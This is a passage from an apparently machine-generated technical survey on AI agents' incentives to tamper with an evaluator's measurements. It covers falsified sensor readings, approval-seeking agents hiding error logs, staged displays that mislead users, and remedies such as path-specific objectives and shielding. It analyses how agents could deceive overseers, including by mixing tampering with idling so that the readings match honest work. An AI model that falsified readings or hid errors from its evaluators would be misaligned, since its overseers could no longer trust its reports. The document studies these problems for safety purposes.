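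The agent still has an incentive to make the user's feedback more informative. This often favours an honest display, because a user who sees what happened gives more useful feedback. But in Emmons and colleagues' example, the assistant makes an ordinary computer look like a GPU machine to find out which type its user prefers. Misleading her about the machine makes her choice more informative to the assistant. The direct-learning result therefore rules out flattery but allows the agent to stage what the user sees. The result also requires the user's feedback to be private. Otherwise, an agent could still seek praise, for example if the praise brought it a second van.

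False readings in the real world can't change a counterfactual agent's reward function, as long as the safe policy used to define that function doesn't tamper with the instruments. But if that function is applied to the evaluator's real readings, the agent can still raise its reward by falsifying them.

### Histories and beliefs that the evaluator cannot read

The existence proof by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues uses a history-based reward function that compares the agent's actions with a policy that performs the task, so it requires the full record of the agent's actions. An evaluator who sees only part of that record can't always tell whether the actions match the policy. If two histories look the same to the evaluator, any reward based on the evaluator's observations must be the same for both, as with Lang and colleagues' observation return.

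The existence proof then needs a stronger premise. In a world without chance, some function of the evaluator's observations picks out the right policy exactly when no unsuitable policy can produce the same observations. With chance involved, no *mixture* of unsuitable policies may produce them with the same probabilities. The earlier invented example fails this test if the agent can also stay idle. Working produces good readings 70% of the time, tampering always does, and idling never does. An agent that tampers with probability 0.7 and otherwise idles produces the same readings as one that works. If the designer pays *g* for good readings and *b* for bad ones, then

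$$0.7g+0.3b\;\le\;\max(g,\,b)$$

so either tampering or idling always pays at least as much as working.

Giving the evaluator a complete action log would restore the original premise, if the agent can't edit the log and the evaluator can understand it. A program can check thousands of commands against a known policy, but the log may not help a person who has to judge whether unfamiliar commands amount to tampering.

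Belief-based rewards have one advantage here. An agent that permanently covers its only camera may lose track of the real diamond, but if it covers only the evaluator's camera, its own sensors can still show where the diamond is, so its belief state is more likely to contain the truth. However, the original remedy requires a reward function that interprets the belief state correctly, and now the evaluator must be able to do this or check that a program does. Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

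Hibbard requires an accurate model of the environment, but this is not enough for an evaluator, because the program that reads the agent's beliefs may be a human simulator. It would then report what a person would conclude from the falsified readings, which adds nothing to them. The agent also still has reasons to influence the readings if people act on those readings, because keeping the predictive model private does not make the evaluator's beliefs private.

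### Agents that maximise approval

Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant need not interfere. In their proof, they replace an interfering action with a more informative one, which lowers neither player's reward because they share a payoff. This step fails if the payoff is approval, because a human who sees an error message gives the agent a lower rating. Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, in which hiding errors earns a higher observation return, is a counterexample to any general claim that approval-maximising agents would not interfere with the logs.

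Emmons and colleagues explain that RLHF fits their framework as a game in which the human can only choose between attempts. The two players nominally share a reward function, but maximising a mistaken estimate of it need not give an optimal pair of policies, so the theorems about optimal pairs don't apply. The theorem that rules out interfering *actions* also requires an assistant with no private information, so it doesn't cover an agent that can see the real parcel behind a false picture.

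The result about calibrated beliefs still holds when the measurements belong to the evaluator, because it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. But it requires the evaluator to know the agent's policy, and evaluators of trained networks rarely do.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the gain an agent makes through a chosen variable. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Examples include a person's political beliefs and a measure of the agent's performance that a different agent uses.

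Write Z for the delicate variable, *a* for the action under consideration and *ā* for a default action. The agent scores *a* as though Z had developed as it would have after *ā*, while everything else responds to *a*:

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\;\mathbf Z_{\bar a},\;a}$$

Here π is the policy the agent expects to follow later. This amounts to deleting the arrows that lead into Z from the action and from the states the action affects. No path then leads from the action through Z to utility, so Farquhar, Carey and Everitt can prove with the path theorem that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

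In the main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in to get the larger reward. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short route as though the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one.

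This agent still responds to changes it did not plan. When a tenth of its actions were random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path that this opened, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A rule against ever using the short path would have prevented this.

The designer can choose the default value of Z by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or keeping Z at its present value. The default must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that several earlier remedies follow this scheme. Current-reward-function optimisation keeps the reward function at its present value. A counterfactual agent takes the value from a safe policy, and decoupled approval takes it from a second action drawn from the agent's own policy.

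### Applying them to the evaluator's measurements

The objective works well for the robot with the falsified record, because its reward depends on real parcels, not the record. If the record is the delicate variable and honest reporting is the default, the robot expects one van whatever it writes, so it gains nothing by lying. It also has no incentive to earn a second van through better work, because the objective doesn't count gains that come through an honest record either.

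If the judgement is the reward, the designer has to choose the delicate variable more carefully. In the invented one-step example, the scores are:

| What the objective holds fixed | Work | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 1 |
| The readings, at what working would have produced | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The condition of the instruments, as intact | 0.7 | 0 |

Holding the readings fixed removes the incentive to tamper, but it also removes the incentive to work, because success affects the reward only through the readings. Holding the instruments' condition fixed removes only the incentive to tamper, because the agent is then rewarded for what intact instruments would have shown about the state it brought about.

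Someone has to know the real state to compute that score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that when part of the state is hidden, the agent may be unable to compute its objective, but a designer who knows the hidden part can. An evaluator who knew the parcel was in a ditch would not need the instruments. In a simulator, the designer does know the real state, but could then usually reward the real outcome directly. The objective is more useful there if the designer can observe the outcome but can't say how good it is.

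Experiments can't generally supply the missing score either. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that, without further assumptions, experiments can identify these path-specific effects only over a single step. For a single step, engineers could let the agent act, replace every instrument with a trusted one, and then take the reading. Over many steps, the evaluator will already have acted on earlier false readings, so the later states are partly a product of the tampering. Replacing the instruments can't reveal what those states would have been without it.

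A further objection is that an agent can still affect a variable as a side effect when it has no incentive to influence it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a variable *stable* if an agent with no such incentive is unlikely to harm it. They tested their method, a path-specific objective, in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system chose articles at random.

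A robot with no incentive to control the evaluator's camera may still knock it over. The damage can also be systematic. Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), pointed out that an agent may consistently influence a variable correlated with its utility, even if it has no incentive to control that variable.

The designer also has to draw the causal graph correctly, decide which variables are delicate and observe at least part of them.

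In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane (2023) compared path-specific objectives with *shielding*, which monitors an agent's policy and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. The agents played two simple games in which they could deceive another player. Both methods prevented deception, but shielding tended to earn more reward. This is encouraging for the evaluator's case because the deceived party was someone other than the agent. However, Sahbane knew the causal graph of each game, and shielding needs a monitor that can recognise deception, which an evaluator with falsified readings may lack.

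### How each result transfers

| Result | With the evaluator's measurements | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Path criterion | Holds | The proof covers any variable in a correct graph |
| The agent protects the observations it needs | Fails if the agent has its own sensors; returns in part if it relies on the evaluator's knowledge | Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note the failure; the partial return is an inference |
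| A sufficiently confident reward-seeking agent tampers | Holds if the judgement is the reward and detection is rare enough | Inference |
| The knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently deceive itself | Gives the evaluator no protection | Inference |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Holds for a TI-ignoring agent if the judgement only updates later reward functions; otherwise fails | Inference |
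| Direct learning | Removes the incentive to win false praise for its own sake, but allows staged scenes | Inference, supported by Emmons and colleagues' example |
| Counterfactual reward function | Protects the learned function, but not the readings it scores | Inference |
| A suitable history-based reward exists | Fails if good and bad histories look alike | Follows from Lang and colleagues' model |
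| Belief-based reward | Requires beliefs that the evaluator can read or check | Inference |
| An assistant need not interfere | Fails if the agent maximises approval | Lang and colleagues' counterexample |
| Path-specific objectives | Remove the incentive if the designer fixes the right variable and can compute the score | Farquhar, Carey and Everitt prove the general result; its use here is an inference |
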